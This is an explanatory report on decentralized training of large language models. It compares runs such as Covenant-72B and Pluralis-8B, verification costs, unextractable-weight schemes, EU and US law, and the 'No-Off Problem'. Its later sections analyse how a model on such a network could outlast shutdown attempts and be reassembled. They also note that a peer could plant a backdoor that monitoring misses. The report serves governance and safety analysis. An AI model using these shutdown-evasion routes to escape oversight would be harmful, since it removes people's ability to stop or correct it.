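Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school and professional subjects. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023, scored 65.6%. In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

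The lead over LLaMA-2-70B came from the last 1.3% of the training text. Lidin and colleagues finished with an annealing phase, in which the learning rate fell quickly while the model trained on 14.2 billion tokens of better text, including instructions, code and mathematics. This raised the MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1% and slightly lowered scores on several easier tests. This is a legitimate technique, but it would also have helped a model trained in a data centre.

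Covenant AI then fine-tuned the model offline on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and exercises. The resulting model solved 63.9% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, against 79.0% for the chat version of K2, a model with 65 billion weights trained in a data centre. It did better than K2 on a harder mathematics test, with 26.3% against 19.1%.

Each peer needed a server with at least eight B200s, which can draw more than ten kilowatts, but some press accounts describe the hardware incorrectly. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Conviction Test* (2026), for example, describes contributors pooling "commodity GPUs over regular home internet connections". The phrase may come from Lidin and colleagues' paper, which says that the peers communicated over "commodity internet", but that refers to the links between the servers.

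### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of educational web text over 40 days. In all, 330 outside machines took part, about 60 at a time. Avraham and colleagues report a steady speed of about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of advertised computing power across all the machines, that is 63% of the speed a cluster of H100s reached with Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

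Much of the lost capacity was in the five middle stages, where the outside machines worked. GPUs there were busy 42–50% of the time, compared with 87% in the first stage and 81% in the last. Pluralis had put more machines in the middle stages than it needed, so that machines leaving would not slow the run. Network delay also slowed contributors. Those with RTX PRO 6000 cards processed an average of 95 batches a minute, compared with 108 for those with L40S cards, although the RTX PRO 6000's peak speed is 39% higher.

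The outsiders' share of the capacity was larger than the 8% shown in the May snapshot of the public dashboard. Avraham and colleagues list each stage's capacity during a stable part of the run. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, which held 30% of the total. If its machines in the middle stages were as fast as its others, outsiders supplied about 44% of the total capacity. Their share of the completed work was probably lower because their machines were idle more often.

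Pluralis judged the model by its training loss, which ended at 2.41. For the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, the company also ran a reference model on a dedicated cluster, with the same text, compression and averaging method. Its loss was slightly lower. The comparison is a fairly direct test of how much unreliable machines raise the loss, but it can't isolate the effect of compression because both models used it. Pluralis had set the learning rate to fall gradually over 154,900 steps. When the run stopped, the rate was still more than 60% of its peak, so a few more weeks of training at falling rates would probably have lowered the loss further.

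### The runs side by side

A common estimate of the computation in a training run is six operations per weight per token: two when the text passes forward through the model and four when the gradients pass back. For Covenant-72B:

$$6 \times 72.7 \times 10^{9} \times 1.1 \times 10^{12} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

The same formula gives 2.6 × 10²² for Pluralis-8B, while Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10²². Most of the difference is probably due to the formula leaving out attention, the part of the calculation that compares tokens with one another.

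The table also includes INTELLECT-1, Nous Research's Consilience and two models trained in data centres. Lidin and colleagues measured all the test scores, which are percentages.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Who could contribute | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | Approved sponsors | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
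| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Whitelisted machines | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone registered on the subnet | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone who passed Pluralis's checks | – | – | – |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | Data centre | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
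| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Data centre | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

The version of Consilience in the table had been trained on only 6% of the text that Nous planned to use. Guessing on MMLU gives about 25%, so this version did no better than chance, although its training had used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1's.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled. The developers used different text, settings and amounts of training. They also divided text into tokens differently, so a trillion tokens is not the same amount of text for every model. Covenant-72B had the advantage of DCLM, which came out a year after LLaMA-2. A controlled test would require training the same 72-billion-weight model on the same text in a data centre, which would mean paying for the whole run again.

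### The gap in computation

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth as many as the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. If the thousandth refers to the top of that range, Grok 4 took about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, 1,250 times as many as Covenant-72B and 23,000 times as many as Pluralis-8B.

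The gap has probably widened since then. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would use about 3 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026, about 6,000 times Covenant-72B's total.

Epoch AI also compared speeds and found a smaller gap. It put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. That speed seems much too high for the 72B run. The run's 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes would take 91 days, which implies an average of about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Counting the work of peers whose updates the validator left out would raise this average by less than half. At 6 × 10¹⁶, the network would be about 5,000 times slower than the data centre.

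Openly developed models can use far more computation if they don't depend on strangers' machines. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing time in a single gift. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December 2026. That comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B used.

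### When the lines would cross

According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralized runs grew by a factor of 600,000 between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year. If the frontier is *G* times ahead, and open and frontier runs grow by factors of *a* and *b* a year, the number of years until they meet is:

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln (a/b)}$$

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years. The table counts from the end of 2025 and shows how much the estimate depends on the inputs. The fourfold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an older study of frontier training. The gap of 7,500 allows for the sixfold efficiency loss that Epoch AI extrapolates for a network of 10,000 nodes.

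| Yearly growth of open runs | Yearly growth of the frontier | Starting gap | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 4-fold | 1,250 | 4.4 |
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 1,250 | 5.1 |
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 7,500 | 6.4 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1,250 | 10.3 |
| 6-fold | 5-fold | 1,250 | 39 |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | 1,250 | Never |

The growth rate of open runs matters most, and there is little reason to expect 20-fold yearly growth to continue for five years. The trend began with projects so small that one company could exceed them by renting a few servers. Staying on the trend in 2026 would have taken a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, 20 times Consilience's total. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that, and Pluralis-8B used even less.

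Epoch AI estimates how large open training networks could become by looking at two existing networks, Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A training run at that speed would complete about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a thirtieth of what Grok 4 took. The computers that secure Bitcoin, together with the buildings that house them, are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

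From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that open runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. These figures are hard to reconcile. At 20-fold a year, even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three years and end before the lines cross. Spread over three to six years, it would average only about fourfold a year, which is slower than the frontier's growth. In the table's second row, the lines cross at about 2 × 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of times more than a network the size of Bitcoin's could perform with today's chips. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that open runs won't catch up this decade, and makes it doubtful that they will soon afterwards.

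### Subnet 3's trillion-parameter plan

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported a plan, announced after Covenant AI left Subnet 3, to train a model with a trillion weights there in about four weeks. TAO Daily called the trillion-weight model a long-term target, to follow models of one billion and 30 billion weights.

Four weeks was not a realistic time for a full pretraining run of a trillion-weight model. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per weight, so the run would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. To finish in four weeks, the network would have had to run about 800 times as fast as Covenant-72B's.

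The subnet instead started a contest in April with a model of 0.9 billion weights, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*, which also reported plans for a model of 24 billion. A later contest, from June to August 2026, produced a model of 8.6 billion weights. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's description on Hugging Face, explains the rules. Each miner takes the best model so far, called the king, and trains it further with any data, method and hardware to produce a challenger. Validators run both models on the same passages and calculate the difference in loss on each passage. They resample these differences 10,000 times to estimate how much of the result could be luck. The challenger becomes king only if a cautious estimate of its advantage is above 0.0015.

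Teutonic-I scored 75.3% on MMLU, eight points more than Covenant-72B, with about an eighth as many weights. But the score is weak evidence of how much computation strangers can pool. The model's description doesn't give the training data or the total computation, or mention any check for test questions in the training text. Miners could also have trained on text that stronger models wrote. The miners worked in relay, and the network kept the 203 challengers that succeeded out of 2,163 and discarded the rest. One miner trains each challenger, so no challenge can use more computing power than that miner has.

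### Hardware for a frontier run

The argument that open networks could reach the frontier has several premises. There must be enough suitable hardware, and the internet must be able to carry the traffic. Owners must be willing to lend their machines, and someone must pay them. The organisers need good data and the skill to use it. The network must be able to do the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

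The easiest premise to defend is that most of the world's AI hardware lies outside the leading labs. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide in late 2025, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Other companies own most of the remaining chips and use them or rent them out. At the speed of Covenant-72B's peers, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 19,000 peers, or 154,000 B200s, for 100 days. With machines like those in Pluralis-8B, it would need about 800,000 machines. The 154,000 B200s are only a few per cent of the world's stock, but the compute needed to match the frontier keeps growing. The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

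Companies can also connect several of their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. A company running its own machines would not have to check strangers' work, so techniques for training over long distances help frontier companies as well as their challengers.

### Can the internet carry it?

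Avraham and colleagues argue that communication gets easier as models grow. Take a stage of *Lₛ* layers that processes *n* tokens in a model of width *d*. Its computation grows with *nLₛd*², while the data it sends on grows with *nd*/*c*, where *c* is the compression factor. The ratio is:

$$\frac{n L_s d^2}{n d / c} = L_s \, d \, c$$

The time available to send each number therefore grows with both the width and the number of layers in a stage. Compression may also improve as models grow. Pluralis's model of 8.6 billion weights is 2.5 times as wide as its model of one billion, but training the larger one sent only 1.3 times as much data per token. Avraham and colleagues caution that two models are not enough to establish a law.

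The machines in a stage must also average their weights. Larger stages have more weights to exchange, but each training step takes longer, so the load on the connection stays about the same. Network delays also matter less, because a fixed delay is a smaller part of a longer step.

The analysis is persuasive for wider models, but a frontier run would also need many more machines. When contributors joined Pluralis-8B, lookups in the shared directory took nine to ten times as long. The last stage limited the speed of the whole run, yet Pluralis kept that stage at 16 machines because more copies would have drifted further apart. At 0.9 billion weights per machine, a trillion-weight model would need about 1,100 stages, and every passage would have to go through all of them and back. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that extra stages add delay. Putting more layers in each stage avoids this,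 but requires more memory than most consumer cards have.

Covenant-72B's method is limited instead by download bandwidth, because every peer downloads every selected update, at about 2 gigabytes each. With 1,000 selected peers, each peer would download 2 terabytes per round, which would take almost nine hours at 500 megabits per second. Peers could average updates in groups and pass on only the results, but they would then have to trust whoever did the averaging in each group. Each peer must also hold the whole model. A model with a trillion weights would require about 110 B200s per peer, so each peer would have to be a small data centre.

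Epoch AI is nevertheless optimistic about bandwidth. It calculates that stronger compression could have let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times as large, with 64 times the computation. Sending data while the machines compute could multiply the computation by another four. Together these would allow about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a fortieth of Grok 4's total. The limit may be higher, since SparseLoCo compresses more than Epoch AI assumed. Training over a network also seems to have reduced quality only modestly so far, since INTELLECT-1 rates about the same on Epoch AI's index of capabilities as an ordinary model trained with a similar amount of computation.

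### Contributors and money

Pluralis-8B had 60 places and more volunteers than it could accept. Tens of machines asked to join on a typical day, and new ones appeared throughout the run. But this does not show that hundreds of thousands of people would join, or that they would stay. During the run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

Payment can attract owners of more expensive hardware, as it did for Covenant-72B. About 24 peers with eight B200s each worked on that run for 91 days, which comes to about 426,000 chip-hours. If a B200 costs $4 an hour to rent, that run would cost $1.7 million, and one 1,250 times as large would cost about $2 billion.

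Bitcoin shows that a token can pay for hardware on that scale. However, its miners earn a currency that people already want to hold, while anyone can copy a model with public weights without paying the people who trained it. Pluralis addresses this by splitting the model so that contributors cannot take a full copy and the network can charge for its use. That might make the model worth investing in, but it has not yet raised money on that scale. Owners of idle machines might accept much less than the market rent, which would lower the bill, but few B200s are idle.

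### Data, skill and reinforcement learning

Open networks have enough public text to start with. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both used public collections, and Marin's developers gathered 18 trillion tokens. The effect of Covenant-72B's annealing phase shows how much the choice of text matters. Frontier companies can pay experts to write material that nobody else has, and they employ large research teams. Defenders of open networks reply that a contest draws on the skill of anyone who wants to enter. Teutonic-I's score gives them some support, though the evidence would be stronger if the winning miners' data were public.

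Reinforcement learning may suit open networks better than pretraining. Most of the work is generating answers, as in INTELLECT-2, and outside machines can do this with a model a few steps out of date, so slow connections matter less. INTELLECT-2's trainers also discarded problems whose answers all earned the same reward, because these taught the model nothing. This moved even more of the work to the outside machines.

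But INTELLECT-2 computed all its gradients on trusted machines, and Prime Intellect trained a much larger successor on a single cluster. Frontier models also learn from long software tasks, which would make it harder to run the code the model writes safely on strangers' machines. Covenant-72B's chat version was trained without reinforcement learning. An open network could pretrain a model and hand it to a company for the rest of its training, but the company would then control the stage that shapes how the model behaves.

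### What verification adds

The published runs give only a rough idea of how much computation checking adds. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates, and the validator used updates from an average of 16.9. If the other peers each did as much computation, the run used 44% more than the model needed. Checking accounts for at most this extra computation, because Covenant AI also wanted spare peers to replace those that left.

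Gauntlet's loss tests take little computation. If the validator tests an update on 100 passages of assigned text and 100 of random text, before and after applying it, it uses about 2% of the computation the peer needed to train on its 5,760 passages. The number of peers is what makes testing difficult at scale. A validator that compared five peers per round, as in Templar-1B, would take 56 days to test 19,000 peers once. To test each of them every ten rounds, it would have to download about 1,900 updates per round. At Covenant-72B's message size, that requires a connection of about 25 gigabits per second, and a larger model would have larger messages. Either the validator would have to be a data centre, or many validators would have to share the work and trust one another's scores.

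The table applies the overheads of several methods to a run the size of Grok 4's. The last two overheads come from much smaller models, and the last covers only light fine-tuning.

| Method of checking | Computation, compared with no checking | Peers needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 19,000 |
| Rerunning a random 4% of peers' work | 1.04 | 20,000 |
| Gauntlet, counting all unused updates | up to 1.44 | up to 28,000 |
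| Two trainers with identical arithmetic | 3.3 | 63,000 |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | about 1,000 | 19 million |

If the sixfold loss of efficiency from training in 10,000 separate copies also applied, every figure in the last column would be six times as large. Gauntlet and random reruns would add much less to the total than this loss, but they are also the methods most likely to miss a backdoor.

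## Whether anyone could control or stop such a model

A model is outside any developer's control if no single party holds any of these four powers:

- starting a training run;
- stopping it;
- choosing the training text and the safeguards;
- deciding who may use the finished weights.

No model yet meets this definition, because every run so far had an operator that could have decided not to start it. But a developer can lose one power and keep the others. Meta, for example, controlled all of LLaMA-2-70B's training but could not retrieve copies of the weights once it had released them. The table compares this kind of release with two kinds of open network.

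| Power | Company that publishes its weights (LLaMA-2-70B) | Open network that publishes its weights (Covenant-72B) | Network in which no participant holds all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | The company | The operator, if enough peers join | The operator, if enough participants join |
| Stopping it | The company | The operator could interrupt it, but peers keep their copies | Whoever runs the essential services, or most participants acting together |
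| Text and safeguards | The company, until someone fine-tunes a copy | Mainly the operator, until someone fine-tunes a copy | Whoever sets the network's rules |
| Using the weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Only people the network serves |

Having many strangers train Covenant-72B, instead of one company, made the model harder to control during the run but made no difference once the weights were public. A company that abandons a run in its own data centre can delete the unfinished model. Each peer in Covenant-72B held a full copy, so an order to stop would have left the latest version on about 24 servers.

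### Weights that no participant holds

Pluralis's plan to pay contributors from what users spend on a model works only if nobody can take a copy and run it elsewhere. Giving each machine one stage is not enough, because an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every stage. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose changing the weights so often that stages from different times don't fit together:

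1. A stage generates a random matrix, *M*, and its inverse, and sends them to the next stage.
2. The first stage multiplies its last weights, *V*, by *M*. The next stage multiplies its first weights, *U*, by the inverse.
3. The two changes cancel, so the model gives the same answers as before:

$$(VM)(M^{-1}U) = VU$$

4. Both stages delete the matrix. After a set time, 30 seconds in one test, they repeat the process with a new one.

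Suppose the matrices are single numbers, and one stage ends by multiplying by 3 while the next begins by multiplying by 4, for a product of 12. Each change multiplies the first weight by some number and divides the second by the same number, so the product stays 12. After successive changes of 2, 5 and 0.5, the weights are 6 and 2, then 30 and 0.4, then 15 and 0.8. An attacker who took the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the third would get 6 × 0.8, or 4.8, instead of 12. Correcting this requires the product of the last two changes, 2.5, but the attacker has seen only the 0.5. In the billion-weight model that Long and colleagues tested, each change is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, which is too large to guess. Someone who held neighbouring stages at consecutive steps would know the one matrix needed, so the network makes newcomers wait two steps before they join.

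On that model, the changes slowed answers by about 3%, added 0.1% to the traffic and used 10% more GPU memory. In training, making the changes every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time and did not affect the final loss. Long and colleagues simulated all this on single machines, so the overhead on a real network could differ.

The protection also depends on the attacker having few machines. Suppose a network has *S* stages with *R* copies of each and fills these places at random, and the attacker owns a share *p* of the available machines. To get a set that fits together, the attacker must hold every stage within three consecutive steps. The chance of managing this at some point in *T* steps is:

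$$1-\Big(1-\big(1-(1-p)^{3R}\big)^{S}\Big)^{T-2}$$

With ten stages, ten copies of each and a change every 30 seconds, an attacker with 0.1% of the machines has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding in a year, while an attacker with 1% has about a 78% chance. The formula assumes that the network reassigns every place at each step. Keeping machines in one stage would make the attack harder. The formula also assumes that each identity has its own GPU, which a hardware check at entry does not guarantee.

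An attacker with stages that didn't fit together could still try to repair them by further training. In the tests, this took at least 60% of the computation needed to train the model from scratch. A quicker attack is to observe the same text passing through a boundary at two different times and calculate the missing matrix from the results. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent. The defence would need thorough testing in a network that sells access, because any customer can send the same prompt twice.

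None of this protects the model from its operator. Stages saved at the same moment can be combined into a complete model, and Pluralis saved checkpoints of all seven stages in Pluralis-8B. A network could ensure that no one could obtain its full weights only if it ran without such an operator.

### The "No-Off Problem"

A company can stop its model by switching off its own servers, but a model on a network without an operator would keep running as long as enough machines stayed online. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) calls this the core risk of the approach that Long's employer, Pluralis, is developing. To stop the model, all participants would have to withdraw within a short time, and they would have a reason to stay if it were profitable.

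"All participants" is slightly too strong, because a divided model stops working when it loses every copy of any one stage. Suppose 1,000 machines hold ten stages, with 100 copies of each. If a government shut down 900 machines at random, the chance of wiping out a stage would be only about 1 in 7,000. If it shut down 990, the model would almost certainly be incomplete. If it knew which machines held one stage, it would need to shut down only those 100. A model with published weights is harder to eliminate, since it survives as long as anyone has a copy.

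A divided model might not stay shut down, though. Participants who had saved their stages at the same moment could put it back together, and if the shutdown took weeks, the remaining machines could copy the stages at risk of being lost.

Long suggests that outsiders could also stop a run during training by joining in large numbers and deliberately sending bad gradients. This would be expensive if participants had to put down deposits that they lost when caught, and it would fail if the network could check every contribution reliably and without much computation. Verification that protects a useful run from saboteurs would therefore also protect a dangerous run from people trying to stop it.

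### Where a government or operator could intervene

Current runs depend on central services, which gives governments and operators several ways to interrupt them. Developers could remove some of those ways by redesigning the network.

The owners of the hardware are the hardest to do without. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that the new methods change how developers can use computing power but don't reduce how much they need. Covenant-72B used about 200 B200 chips at a time, and a government could approach their owners or the data centres that housed them. Hundreds of consumer graphics cards in private homes would be much harder to reach, especially across several countries.

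Some researchers worry that governments won't notice such training. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from simulations that a determined developer could exceed existing compute limits by spreading hardware over many small sites, though at a higher cost. Rahman recommends a combination of AI chip registries, inspections, ordinary intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade.

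Secrecy is less of a concern with open networks, because they have to advertise for contributors. Bittensor lists its participants' keys on a public ledger. A government would know about the training run but might not know who owned the machines. A chip registry would help identify the owners of data-centre chips, and the owners of consumer cards if it covered those too.

Storage and cloud companies are easier to replace. Cloudflare could have interrupted Covenant-72B, but only until the peers found storage elsewhere. A redesigned network could spread its files over several providers or send them directly between peers, as INTELLECT-1 did. An order to one provider would then do little more than delay the run.

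The people who maintain the code currently have more power. Pluralis could have ended Pluralis-8B by refusing to renew credentials, and on Bittensor a small group can change the rules of the whole network. A government could order these people to stop a run or release an update that shuts it down. If the code is public and no credential is needed, participants could ignore the update and continue with the old version. They would still have to agree on new settings and fix faults, which was difficult even for full-time teams. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised, although developers were aiming for this.

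Exchanges can put pressure only on training runs that pay contributors in a token they trade. If exchanges stopped trading TAO, peers on Bittensor would find it harder to turn their rewards into money for electricity and chips. Some would leave, though probably over weeks rather than at once. Volunteers, such as those in Pluralis-8B, would have no reason to leave. A network could weaken this pressure by switching to another token or paying contributors from what users spend on the model, but it could not remove the pressure, because contributors would still need ordinary money for their bills.

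### Which laws apply

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³, well above this threshold. Pluralis-8B is below it, though a smaller model can still count if it handles a wide range of tasks competently. The table compares both runs with this and other thresholds, using the measured 3.1 × 10²² operations for Pluralis-8B.

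| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ | 480% of the threshold | 31% |
| EU: presumed "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| California and New York: frontier model | 10²⁶ | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Proposed international agreement, described by Rahman | Monitoring from 10²², ban on pretraining above 10²⁴ | Monitored | Monitored |

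The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model for download counts as placing it on the market, even if the company is based outside the EU. Covenant AI seems to fit this description, since it designed the run, prepared the text and published the model. The peers are more like its suppliers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the provider of a model developed by a consortium is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. This rule would be hard to apply to a network whose founders had left and whose participants had signed no contracts.

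Providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training text. They must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open source. Covenant-72B may qualify for this exemption, depending on its licence and whether a regulator would count Bittensor's token as a way of making money from the model. A model with unextractable weights would not qualify, because its weights would not be public and users would pay for access. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

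The EU's AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A recent law postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The office can demand information, impose fines and order a recall, but it may struggle to do this for many small providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. A recall could make Covenant AI take down its files, but it would not delete the copies that others had downloaded.

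The law also does little to constrain people who change a published model. Someone who fine-tunes it becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Covenant AI's fine-tuning, which turned the model into a chat assistant, used about 1.3%. Removing a model's safeguards would probably take no more than that.

US state laws don't cover current open training runs. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to a person who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or initiates such training. In a run that large, the network's operator would probably be covered, but a peer that supplied a thousandth of the computation would not. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller developers must publish basic information about each frontier model and report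 serious incidents. An open network could therefore train a frontier model but have too little revenue to face the strictest duties.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The insurance publisher IRMI explains that the act uses the same threshold and covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. A few peers in the state might bring a network under the law, but the state would still have to find someone to hold responsible.

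### The case for open networks

Supporters mainly argue that if only a few companies can afford the best models, those companies will influence everyone who relies on them. Long gives the example that if most students learn from AI tutors built on a few models, the owners of those models will help decide what a generation believes. Smaller countries could not afford models of their own, but they could contribute computing power to a shared one and have a say in its design. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) likewise presents open training as a way for networks of smaller actors to build capable models.

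Pluralis Research's *A Third Path* also promises guaranteed access, since no single company could withdraw the model or cut off a country. The lack of an off switch worries critics, but it would also make this access reliable. Another possible benefit, according to Kryś and colleagues, is that people could let a model learn from private data without handing the data to a company.

How far this would spread power depends on the network's rules. Long proposes giving contributors ownership in proportion to the work they do, and accepts that those with more computing power would have more influence. Owners of large data centres could join, so a wealthy company might buy control of a network meant to limit its power. Pluralis probably supplied more than half of the capacity in its own run, and Covenant AI left Bittensor, complaining that one man controlled the network.

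Participants in an open network can train on data that the others never see. Peer D, from the earlier example, added harmful passages that appeared in no public dataset, and the other participants saw only its update. Long therefore goes too far in also arguing that open networks would remove the risk of poisoned models because everyone would know the design and the training data.

### The case against them

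Critics worry most about who would answer for a harmful model. Kryś and colleagues warn that in a fully decentralised network, it might not be obvious who is accountable or where to intervene. A company can add safeguards to its service, ban abusive users and withdraw a faulty version. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can do these things for every copy.

Unextractable weights would solve part of this problem, because no single user could fine-tune away the safeguards, and a correction would reach all users at once. Long counts this as an advantage over published weights. But participants would have to agree on the safeguards and on each correction, and those who earned money from the model might vote against anything that reduced its use.

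The same design would also keep out people with good reasons to examine the model. Long and colleagues acknowledge that it prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help people offer harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use. Such monitoring could catch misuse that is visible in the model's answers, but it would probably miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

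### What depends on frontier capability

Several of these concerns already apply to small models. Nobody can withdraw Covenant-72B, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune it, and one of the peers that trained it could have planted a backdoor. Its weights take up about 145 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits would cut that to about 36 gigabytes, so two good consumer graphics cards could run the model. Restricting access to data-centre chips would therefore do little to limit its use.

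However, the extra harm from releasing it is probably small because models with similar scores were already available to download. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging open networks by this added risk. They think governments may not need to intervene if the networks stay well behind the frontier and defences keep up.

The larger claims on both sides depend on much more capable models. Covenant-72B cannot end the dominance of the leading companies, give small countries a frontier model or persuade people to keep it running against their own interests. None of this is likely soon, because open training runs are thousands of times smaller than frontier ones.

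A model can be dangerous without being the best in the world. If a certain level of ability is enough to help with a serious cyberattack, a model from an open network that reaches that level three years after the leading companies could still help with one. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws. Thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations could miss such a model if better methods let developers train it with less computation.
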